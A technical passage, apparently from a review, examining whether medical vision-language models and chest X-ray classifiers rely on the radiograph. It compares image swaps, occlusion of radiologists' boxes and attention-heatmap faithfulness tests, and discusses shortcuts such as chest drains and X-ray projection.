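Removing the radiograph is a simpler test than swapping patients, but the result can depend on what replaces it. When Lotfinia and colleagues substituted random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered no to every finding question they answered. Gemma often declined, replying to 1,562 of the cat photographs, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The three models' accuracy therefore equalled the share of answered questions for which no was correct. With more healthy patients in the collection, accuracy without the radiograph would have been higher, and the same models would have looked less dependent on the image.

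With no image, Qwen answered yes to 30.5% of the finding questions, compared with none when given noise. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies how rewording a question affects medical models, found much closer agreement between image substitutes, with results for noise and a plain white image within 2% of each other. Stable answers can also be misleading. In the same paper, MedGemma-27B gave the same answers with and without visual information in 84–89% of cases, so it may have been consistent across rewordings partly because it relied on the text.

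Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compared several substitutes on the same questions. They used 100 questions from each of four collections, PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which cover microscope images and various scans as well as radiographs. Besides the real image, the models saw a uniform grey image, a scrambled image whose square pieces were in random order, or no image. These are the percentages of correct answers:

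| Model | Real | Grey | Scrambled | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| The same, trained further on medical text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| The same, trained further on medical images and text | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The model with further training on medical images lost only 4 points when it received no image, although it lost 12.5 with a grey one. The original Qwen model lost 22 points without an image, so the further training apparently made the model better at answering without one. Zafar and colleagues write that the further-trained model did worst on real images, but their table shows that it did best on them.

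To try to fix the problem, they trained CORAL from the same Qwen model, rewarding it for correct answers and for changing its answer when a look-alike image replaced the real one. Accuracy on real images rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). But CORAL gave the same answer to the real and scrambled images for 69.8% of questions, compared with 51.8% for the original model. An earlier paper by members of the same team, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), warns that a model can become more accurate with the correct image while its answers depend on the image less often.

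Zafar and colleagues also report that CORAL got fewer questions wrong with the real image but right with the scrambled one. The rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, which they interpret as less hallucination. Some of this drop is expected from a model that changes fewer answers, because only a changed answer can go from wrong to right.

They tested look-alikes separately, on ten collections with 500 questions each, using Qwen models and the two further-trained versions but not CORAL. A look-alike is the image that CLIP rates as most similar to the original among those with a different recorded answer. Replacing the original image with its look-alike lowered the models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical collections, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The original answer still counted as correct, so the medical scores should have fallen much further if the models had followed the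 new images.

The contrast may overstate the difference between medical and everyday images. The look-alikes that Zafar and colleagues pooled for training had an average similarity to the original of about 0.97, where 1 is identical, so some pairs may have differed very little. Their selection rule also compares recorded answers without requiring the two images to share a question. A film with the answer "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" could be paired with one whose recorded answer is "left lung", even if the second patient's heart is enlarged too. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by matching every swap on the label for the finding in the question.

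### Hiding the marked region

Swapping images can show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image it depends on. To test the part that a heatmap is supposed to highlight, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle on each of the 452 films that had boxes, then asked the question again. They counted how many correct answers changed from yes to no.

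The black rectangle might itself confuse a model, so they also covered a matched region of the same size, usually the box's mirror image. MedGemma-1.5-4B had 373 correct answers. Covering the marked region changed 125 of them, or 33.5%, and covering the matched region changed 57, or 15.3%. The difference is

$$33.5 - 15.3 = 18.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

or 68 answers. Without the control, the role of the marked region would have looked nearly twice as large. The choice of control matters too: with the second rectangle in a far corner of the image, only 5.6% of answers changed and the difference was 27.9 points.

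| System | Changed, marked region hidden (%) | Changed, matched region hidden (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Image-only reference | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the differences for the first four systems are statistically significant, so the marked regions do affect their answers. The matched control may be too strict. Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) usually occurs on both sides, so the control rectangle, which covers the mirror image of the box, can hide real evidence. On films with edema, that rectangle changed between a third and more than half of the vision-language models' correct answers.

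The averages also hide large differences between findings. These are the percentages of correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden:

| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-VL-32B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 50.0 | 29.6 | 69.7 | 4.9 |
| Pneumonia | 46.2 | 34.5 | 53.1 | 17.4 |
| Enlarged heart | 48.0 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| Consolidation | 9.2 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 1.4 |
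| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 5.9 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Atelectasis | 27.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lung opacity | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | Too few | Too few | 45.5 | 25.0 |

When the heart was covered with a black rectangle, Qwen still called it enlarged in 97% of the cases it had got right with the heart visible. This may not count against a heatmap that highlights the heart, because a rectangle that reaches the heart's edges is as wide as the heart, and a model could still compare that width with the width of the chest. Filling the area with a heart of normal size would be a better test.

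The swaps help explain the zeros for atelectasis. When the new film had the opposite label, three of the four systems that use the image changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers about atelectasis, whereas all four changed 66.7% to 91.6% for pneumonia and consolidation. A model can therefore use the image in general but barely use it for one finding. Someone who wants to rely on a heatmap for atelectasis needs a swap test for that finding rather than an average over 13 findings.

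Gemma's answers also depended on the marked region more often for standard back-to-front films (72.1%) than for front-to-back films (21.0%), which mostly come from portable machines used for sicker patients. But the two groups had different mixes of findings, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for this.

### Radiologists under the same test

Two radiologists and the eight systems answered the same questions about 200 films, half of which showed the finding. The radiologists answered 86.0% and 82.0% correctly, and the systems 50.0% to 73.0%. The systems that use the image made most of their errors on films without the finding. They reported a finding on 40% to 49% of those films, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. The radiologists had the advantage of larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224.

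When a black rectangle hid the marked region, one radiologist changed 38.4% of correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%, which falls between the two radiologists' rates. MedGemma-1.5-4B's rate of 33.5% is therefore not low by human standards, and a target of 100% would be unreasonable.

The radiologists were told to give their best judgement from the rest of the film if a box covered what they needed, so their results partly measure how much evidence remained outside the box. Two radiologists also reviewed 120 of the boxes and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding. On films where one of them considered the box accurate, the radiologists changed more of their answers (62.2% and 24.4%).

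In a second set of 80 films, all with the finding present, one radiologist changed none of 47 correct answers when the marked region was hidden. This does not show that the radiologist ignored the films. LLaVA-Med-7B also changed none of its answers on this set. It answered yes for every film, which was always correct, so it scored 100%, higher than any of the three radiologists who read the set.

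### Evidence outside the box

A system can rely on the image and still have a low occlusion figure, as the image-only reference shows. On the 1,852 finding questions, it had the highest balanced accuracy of all eight systems, 68.5%, and a plain accuracy of 72.2%. Its answers also followed the label most closely when the patient changed. Yet hiding the marked region changed only 27 of its 430 correct answers, or 6.3%. Lotfinia and colleagues had fitted its classifiers on images that included some of the test films, which might have inflated its accuracy. But on the 1,400 films without boxes, its balanced accuracy was lower for the films used in fitting than for the others.

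The finding may extend beyond the box. Of the 452 cases, 176 came from films with two or more boxes for the same finding, and the black rectangle covered only one of those boxes. A disease also tends to occur with other visible signs. A patient with edema often has an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and may have tubes and monitoring leads. These all remain visible when one patch of lung is blacked out.

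Results from older image classifiers suggest that useful information lies outside the lungs. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports its best results on unmasked radiographs. Blacking out everything beyond a tight outline of the lungs lowered the F1 score, and a looser outline recovered part of the loss. Some of the information outside the lungs is legitimate, since the heart is there, but some may be a shortcut.

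Hiding the region that contributes most to an answer may not change the answer. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for edema and outputs yes if the total is above zero. The marked region contributes 2, the enlarged heart 1.5 and the fluid around the lungs 1, and the starting value is −1. The total is 3.5, a probability of about 97%. Hiding the marked region with a rectangle lowers the total to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The answer is still yes, so by this test the region had no effect.

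The confidence figures fit this explanation. For the image-only reference, average confidence was 68.7% in the correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden and 91.2% in those that didn't. The three vision-language models that use the image showed the same pattern, though for Gemma the gap was only 97.9% to 99.7%. Answers near the borderline change more easily, so most of the effects that occlusion detects are in those answers. A doctor therefore can't use high confidence as a sign that the answer depended on the marked region. Recording the change in the model's score, not just whether the answer changed, would reveal smaller effects, and hiding one patch at a time would show where in the image they come from.

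## Whether the heatmap shows what the answer depends on

Hiding one patch at a time gives a map of what an answer depends on, and a faithful heatmap ought to resemble that map. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the two. They asked models yes-or-no questions about radiographs from PadChest, a public collection, and recorded the margin m, which is the score for the model's answer minus the score for the other answer. They then filled patch i with grey, ran the model again to get a new margin m_i, and computed the change:

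$$\delta_i = m - m_i$$

A positive δ_i means the patch supported the answer, and a negative one means the model became surer of its answer without the patch. Doing this for all 256 patches produces a 16×16 occlusion map. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared it with the last-token attention map using Spearman's correlation, which ranks the patches on each map and measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

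They tested MedGemma-4B, two versions they had fine-tuned to answer consistently when the question is reworded, and two models from other families. The table's last two columns give the share of each map that lies inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Occlusion map in the box | Attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, base | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
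| MedGemma-4B, 5 layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all 34 layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8×8 grid) | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the hotter patches tended to matter slightly less to the answer. The tendency is statistically significant but tiny, since a correlation of −0.098 has a square of about 0.01. The fine-tuned versions in the table were trained on 500 questions, and versions trained on 12,000 had similar correlations (−0.115 and −0.145).

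LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so its occlusion map records very small changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.5% in the table as a sign that the model barely uses the image. This is weaker evidence because the 0.5% is a share, which shows where the effects are but not how large they are.

The sign of the correlation also depends on which collection of radiographs is used. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Together, the two collections suggest that the heat on a patch gives almost no information about whether the answer depends on that patch.

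### How high a good heatmap could score

A correlation near zero looks terrible if a good heatmap would score close to 1, but a good heatmap might score far lower. Suppose that k of the n patches matter to the answer and the heatmap ranks exactly those k patches highest. The other patches have almost no effect, so noise decides their order on the occlusion map. If the order within each group is random, the expected correlation is

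$$\rho = \frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}$$

If 10 of 256 patches matter, this is only 0.11. If 30 matter, the size of the heart box in an earlier example, it is 0.31. A heatmap that highlighted every relevant patch could therefore score lower than LLaVA-RAD did.

The usual remedy is a positive control, a case in which the test should succeed. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two chest X-ray classifiers as positive controls, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, both with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They state that the classifiers pass all three parts of their protocol, but they report no patch-occlusion correlation for either one. In their detailed results, they report only that DenseNet passed the comparison with radiologists' marks and the insertion test (described below). The correlation test therefore has no positive control. If Grad-CAM on DenseNet scored 0.3, MedGemma's −0.098 would be strong evidence against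 its attention maps, but if it scored 0.02, the test could not tell good heatmaps from bad ones.

### The comparison with radiologists' marks

A comparison with the outlines in CheXlocalize did include the classifiers, and its results are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion suggests. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat inside the outline, and the heatmap from DenseNet, the control, had 20.9%.

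The pointing scores are close too. DenseNet's hottest point was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention from the fully fine-tuned MedGemma and 51% for gradient times attention in one version. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared each score with its shuffled result. DenseNet scored 12.5 points above its shuffled result, and gradient times attention scored 17.1 points above its own in one MedGemma version. Their statement that both classifiers produced larger gaps than the vision-language models is therefore wrong for DenseNet on this measure.

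For the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, gradient times attention beat shuffling on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The two exceptions were pneumothorax, with eight cases, and lung lesions, with one. But if shuffling moves the heat around within an image, a heatmap that marked the same spot on every film could also beat it. Of the other heatmaps, attention rollout hit the outline in only 0.3% of cases, and Qwen3-VL's attention never hit it.

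The results with the PadChest boxes were more negative. MedGemma's attention coverage was 0.037 for the true box (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.044), 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a distant one. Because the shifted box's value lies within the true box's interval, the evidence that the true box had no advantage is clearer than the evidence that it had a disadvantage. LLaVA-RAD's coverage of the true box was 0.012.

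Fine-tuning raised the pointing score of MedGemma's raw attention from 7.2% to 42.9%, while the correlation with the occlusion map went from −0.098 to −0.168. The two measurements come from different collections, so they don't show that better pointing made the maps less faithful. But someone judging the maps by eye would have concluded that the fine-tuned model was much better grounded. After fine-tuning, the model also used the image less, and up to 77.9% of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text.

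### What patch occlusion can miss

An occlusion map can misrepresent what an answer depends on, partly because of the grey fill. Healthy lung is dark on a radiograph, so a grey square there may look like an opacity. If the model has said that there is no pneumonia, the square could lower the margin by looking like disease, which would make the healthy patch under it seem important. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the measurement with other fills and found no positive correlation under any of them, so grey alone is less likely to explain the result.

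The occlusion map is also as coarse as the heatmap, so it can't separate a small nodule from the rib and lung in the same patch. If the nodule sits where four patches meet, hiding one patch leaves three quarters of it visible.

Large findings are a problem because the model may need only part of them. For example, an opacity might cover two patches, and the model's margin might be 2 if at least one patch is visible and −1 if neither is.

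| Hidden | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| First patch | 2 | 0 |
| Second patch | 2 | 0 |
| Both patches | −1 | 3 |

Both patches have a value of zero on the occlusion map, although the answer depends entirely on the pair. A heatmap that highlighted them would be right, but this would lower its correlation with the occlusion map. Hiding groups of patches together would solve this, but 256 patches have 32,640 possible pairs.

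The image network can also duplicate evidence, because it mixes information between patches before passing them to the language model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked the text in several general-purpose models from drawing on an object's patches, in one layer or six layers at a time. The models became much worse at stating where the object was but named it almost as well as before. The information needed to name it may have reached the text through other patches or through the unblocked layers.

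Missed evidence of this kind would weaken a true relationship and push the correlation towards zero. It does not easily explain a negative correlation.

### Attention sinks and the negative sign

Attention sinks, patches that draw heavy attention whatever the question, could partly explain why a heatmap may not show what the answer depends on. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied these patches in general-purpose models such as LLaVA-1.5. They identified sink patches by extreme values in a few fixed positions of the patches' vectors. The start-of-text marker has extreme values in the same positions. When they blocked the text from drawing on the sink patches, the models performed about as well as before, whereas blocking the same number of random patches caused a large drop in performance.

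*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) adds that the vectors of these sinks are nearly the same across images, with similarities above 0.95. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* found that background patches in chest X-ray models have unusually large vectors, which divert attention from the diseased area.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Sadanandan and Behzadan did not divide their maps by those for a generic prompt, so any sinks remain in their maps. They also repeated the comparison using only the size of each effect, so that a patch counted as important whether it supported or opposed the answer. The correlation for MedGemma's raw attention then fell from −0.098 to −0.263, which is what sinks would produce.

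A sink patch receives a lot of attention but has almost no effect on the answer, so it ranks near the bottom when researchers order patches by size of effect. In that ranking, 25 sinks, a tenth of the image, would be enough to produce a correlation of −0.26 even if attention to all the other patches were random, according to the formula above with its sign reversed. When researchers rank patches by signed effect instead, sinks fall somewhere in the middle, below the patches that support the answer and above those that oppose it.

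This explanation is incomplete, because integrated gradients does not use attention weights and its correlation was just as negative. These are the results for base MedGemma, ignoring the direction of the effects:

| Heatmap | Correlation with size of effect |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 |
| Gradient times attention | −0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 |
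| Winsor-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | −0.059 |
| RISE | +0.010 |

The agreement between the first four methods could mean that MedGemma's heatmaps are unfaithful however they are computed, or that something is odd about the occlusion maps. Integrated gradients and patch occlusion are both supposed to measure how much each area contributes to the output, but here they broadly disagree. Running the same comparison on a classifier would help show which method is at fault.

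### Insertion and deletion tests

A deletion test removes the patches in order of heat, hottest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so confidence should rise quickly. In both cases the result is the area under the confidence curve, which is close to the average confidence over K steps:

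$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y(I_k)$$

Here I_k is the image after step k. A good heatmap gives a low area for deletion and a high area for insertion. Because these tests remove many patches together, they can detect evidence that single-patch occlusion misses.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan restored patches in the order of DenseNet's heatmap, it scored 0.690 on insertion, compared with 0.666 in random order. They call this difference of 0.024 a real effect, and it is statistically significant. They call the differences for the vision-language models, tested on 200 cases each, uniformly small because none exceeded 0.024, though the largest was about the same size as DenseNet's. The DenseNet control therefore shows that the test can detect an effect, but not that classifiers do much better than the vision-language models.

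The fill matters here even more than in patch occlusion, because most of the image eventually disappears. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured its influence on a breast MRI classifier with the slice transformer design of Müller-Franzes and colleagues. They removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, using the lowest intensity in the image, or blocking all attention to them inside the network. Lower deletion scores are better:

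| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order with black fill, but the same heatmaps from the same classifier were far better than random when attention was blocked instead. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that solid black or white looks so unlike any scan that it disrupts the classifier wherever it appears. An unsuitable fill can therefore make a useful heatmap look worthless.

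Their results also contradict any general claim that attention is unfaithful. With attention blocked, last-layer attention had a deletion score of 0.407 and rollout 0.413, both clearly better than the random baseline of 0.512. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) earlier applied similar removal tests to the attention maps of a chest X-ray classifier. But both studies concern image classifiers, whose attention weights are used only to classify the image. A model that generates text also has to process a question and form a sentence. The breast classifier was also only moderately accurate, correctly sorting 57% of cases into three categories. Nobody seems to have repeated the attention-blocking version of the test on MedGemma.

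Insertion and deletion tests also favor some heatmap methods over others. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces a method based on altering the image and predicts that its maps will do well because the tests alter the image in a comparable way. RISE and occlusion maps have the same advantage over attention maps.

### A second team's test on chest radiographs

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They looked for cases where the radiologist's box demonstrably mattered to the model, instead of building an occlusion map. They started with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" and six models, including two versions of MedGemma.

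They kept a question for a given model only if the model answered correctly, its answer changed when the image editor RadEdit repainted the box without the finding, and its answer stayed the same when RadEdit repainted everything outside the box. Repainting avoids the grey square but relies on the editor to produce realistic tissue. For direct yes-or-no answers, 1,880 of roughly 37,000 combinations of model and question met these conditions, or about 5%.

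Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 ways of locating the evidence, most of them heatmaps. By default, they kept the hottest tenth of each heatmap and drew boxes around those areas. The table covers two of the three collections. It shows how much of the highlighted area was inside the radiologist's box and how much of the box was highlighted, as shares averaged over the six models.

| Method | ImaGenome: highlight inside box | ImaGenome: box highlighted | PadChest-GR: highlight inside box | PadChest-GR: box highlighted |
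|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3% | 99.9% | 22.7% | 100% |
| Best attention head | 48.2% | 19.1% | 31.4% | 23.5% |
| Attention rollout | 12.7% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8% | 80.6% | 26.0% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4% | 13.5% | 33.9% | 20.7% |
| Occlusion | 60.3% | 36.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% |

Gradient-weighted attention highlighted nearly every box in full, presumably because it highlighted nearly the whole image. If so, its scores of 39.3% and 22.7% are roughly the share of the image that the boxes cover, which is the chance level for the other methods. By that standard, rollout scored far below chance, which agrees with the negative correlations that Sadanandan and Behzadan found. Occlusion scored 1.5 to 1.9 times chance.

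Xiong and colleagues got a partly contrary result, with the best attention head in each model scoring 1.2 to 1.4 times chance. They used 144 marked questions to choose the best layer and head for each model, whereas Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged all the heads in 11 layers. Some heads may therefore weakly track the evidence even if the average doesn't. A hospital would need its own marked cases to find them.

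The threshold limited some scores, since the hottest tenth of an image can't fill a box that covers 39% of it. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold for three methods. The average IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. But gradient-weighted attention, which highlights nearly everything, averaged about 26.3% over the same questions, so the tuned heatmaps were no better by this measure than highlighting the whole radiograph.

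MedFocus did better, with an average IoU of 37.9%. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and selects the region or pair of regions whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. Blacking out the selected region lowered that probability to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.57 for a region of the same size elsewhere. The result favours measuring dependence directly, but MedFocus usually selected one or both lungs, which is too coarse for a nodule. Its developers also built the benchmark, which relies on changing the image and so may favour methods that do the same.

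The three checks exclude some legitimate evidence. A model that compares the heart with the width of the chest might change its answer when RadEdit repaints the background, and the benchmark would then exclude the question. The benchmark also requires only that the boxed area was necessary for the answer, so the answer may have depended on other areas too. A heatmap that highlighted those areas would lose points.

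### When the evidence is outside the object

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, asked a related question about general-purpose models and everyday images. They corrupted an image with noise, then restored the original vector of a single patch at a single layer and measured how much of the lost score came back:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

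A Γ near 1 means that restoring that one vector recovers nearly the whole score. Over 100 samples in CLIP, the correlation between Γ and the patch's overlap (IoU) with the object's box was 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the patches driving the output are often outside the object. If that holds for radiographs, a faithful heatmap would often look wrong to a doctor.

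IoU exaggerates the mismatch, however. Kumar S and colleagues give an example of a patch with a strong effect (Γ of 0.718) and little overlap, with an IoU of 0.049. But a single patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05, so the patch in the example could be in the middle of the object. Other influential patches had no overlap at all, which is better evidence of a mismatch. The researchers describe their results for the larger models as preliminary.

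### The older dispute about attention

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions years before anyone drew them on radiographs for these models. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that the words with the largest attention weights in text classifiers were not necessarily the most important to the prediction, and that quite different weights could lead to the same prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes a particularly worrying case where altered weights highlighted irrelevant words but the classification stayed the same.

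Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They confirmed that such alternative weights exist for some tasks, but argued that this doesn't make the learned weights meaningless. A simpler network made better predictions when its attention was fixed to the learned weights than when it was fixed to the alternatives. They also pointed out that the dispute depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes a more practical objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure importance.

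Both sides studied small text classifiers that used attention weights to combine the words shortly before the output. In MedGemma, information can also take the indirect routes that a last-token map leaves out. The older findings therefore give no reason to expect attention to be more faithful in a medical vision-language model.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds the requirement that a faithful explanation also show whether an area counted for or against the answer. Raw attention can't meet this requirement because its weights are never negative. When a model reports pneumonia, its attention heatmap could show both lungs in red, even if an opacity in the right lung made that answer more likely and the clear left lung made it less likely.

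### Well-placed and badly placed heatmaps

Sadanandan and Behzadan's broader claim, that classifiers pass where vision-language models fail, is not well supported. The classifiers scored close to the best vision-language results on CheXlocalize, and the paper gives no occlusion correlation for them. The paper's narrower, practical claim is that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable test of grounding. The missing correlation doesn't undermine that claim, because a doctor who treats a heatmap as evidence needs some reason to think it highlights the regions the answer depends on, and neither team found more than a weak relationship between attention and that dependence.

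If attention doesn't follow what the answer depends on, the location of an attention heatmap can neither confirm nor refute that the answer is grounded. On PadChest, Qwen3-VL had 19.8% of its attention in the radiologist's box but only 3.1% of its occlusion map, so its heatmap overstated the role of the marked region. Base MedGemma had 8.7% of its attention and 14.8% of its occlusion map in the box, so its heatmap understated the region's role. Qwen3-VL therefore ranks higher by attention and MedGemma by occlusion.

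CheXagent's software provides no attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its grounding without a heatmap. They compared how much the margin changed when they covered the radiologist's box and when they covered a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box changed the margin more, by 0.568 with grey fill and 0.692 with blurring. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038 (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.100). CheXagent's answers therefore depended on the marked region in VinDr-CXR, but there was no clear sign that they did in PadChest.

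## How a heatmap can cover the right region and still mislead

Even a faithful heatmap shows only a location. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay on a radiology blog, uses the hip as an example. A map that is red over the joint can't show whether the model responded to the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how far the socket covers the head. A doctor may assume the model used the feature she would have used.

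### Drains and pneumothorax

A chest drain is a tube that ends where the air of a pneumothorax has collected, so the two can lie side by side on the film, sometimes within one cell of a 16×16 heatmap. A model that detects the tube could therefore produce the same faithful map as one that detects the air.

The evidence that models use the tube comes first from image classifiers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest tube. Its AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. In the test set, 80% of pneumothoraces had a tube. Because the tube is the treatment, the classifier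 did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

A classifier could score lower without drains even if it doesn't detect them, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), also a study of classifiers, offers better evidence. It found that the predicted probability of pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, even on films without a pneumothorax.

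There is less evidence for vision-language models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six matching models, and all of them did worse on pneumothorax films without drains, though pneumothorax size might again explain some of the difference. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of one such model's image network. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 among films with drains and 0.812 among films without.

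That gap is small, but it reveals little about whether the classifiers rely on drains, because every film within a group has the same drain status, so the drain can't help separate films with a pneumothorax from films without one. The drain labels are also doubtful. A program assigned them for the films without pneumothorax and marked 46% of those in the test set as having a drain. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that the program had labelled drain-free. They see signs of the shortcut in how the classifiers' confidence grows from layer to layer, but advise caution because of the labels.

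A balanced test set would give a clearer answer. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. Two invented models show why this works:

| Film | Model that detects the drain | Model that detects the air |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | No | Yes |
| No pneumothorax, drain | Yes | No |
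| No pneumothorax, no drain | No | No |

If 75% of pneumothorax films have a drain and 75% of the others don't, the drain detector scores 75%. On a balanced set it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A doctor who sees only films from the first row, each with a red patch in the right place, can't tell the two models apart.

### The heart's usual place

A model should base its answer about heart size on the heart, whether the heart is enlarged or normal. If it does, a faithful heatmap will be red near the middle of the chest for almost every patient. A doctor could predict that before seeing the X-ray, so she learns almost nothing from the heatmap about a particular patient's heart.

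The heart's outline can also affect an answer for reasons unrelated to heart disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained image classifiers to detect COVID-19. The heatmaps marked the heart's outline and the diaphragm as important, although radiologists don't routinely use either to assess for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these areas probably reflected differences in patient positioning and X-ray projection between the films with COVID-19 and those without.

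Projection matters even more for a question about heart size. On a front-to-back film, the heart is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. These films also tend to show sicker patients. A vision-language model could learn to answer "enlarged" whenever the heart's shadow looks like one from a front-to-back film. A heatmap highlighting the heart would then accurately show the region the model used, even though the model was recognizing the projection instead of judging heart size. Testing the model on normal and enlarged hearts from films with the same projection would expose this, because it could no longer use projection to tell them apart.

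### Competing diagnoses

Effusion (fluid around the lung), collapsed lung and pneumonia can all make the base of a lung look white on a scan. A model would rely on that white area whichever one it chose, so its heatmap for "effusion" could look just like its heatmap for "pneumonia". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same argument with an everyday image, where the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could be essentially the same.

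For yes-or-no questions, some heatmap methods guarantee identical maps. If p is the probability of yes and 1 − p the probability of no, then for any pixel x_i

$$\left|\frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient map that ignores the sign therefore gives every pixel the same score for both answers. A last-token attention map is also the same for every answer the model might give, because it comes from the step before the answer begins.

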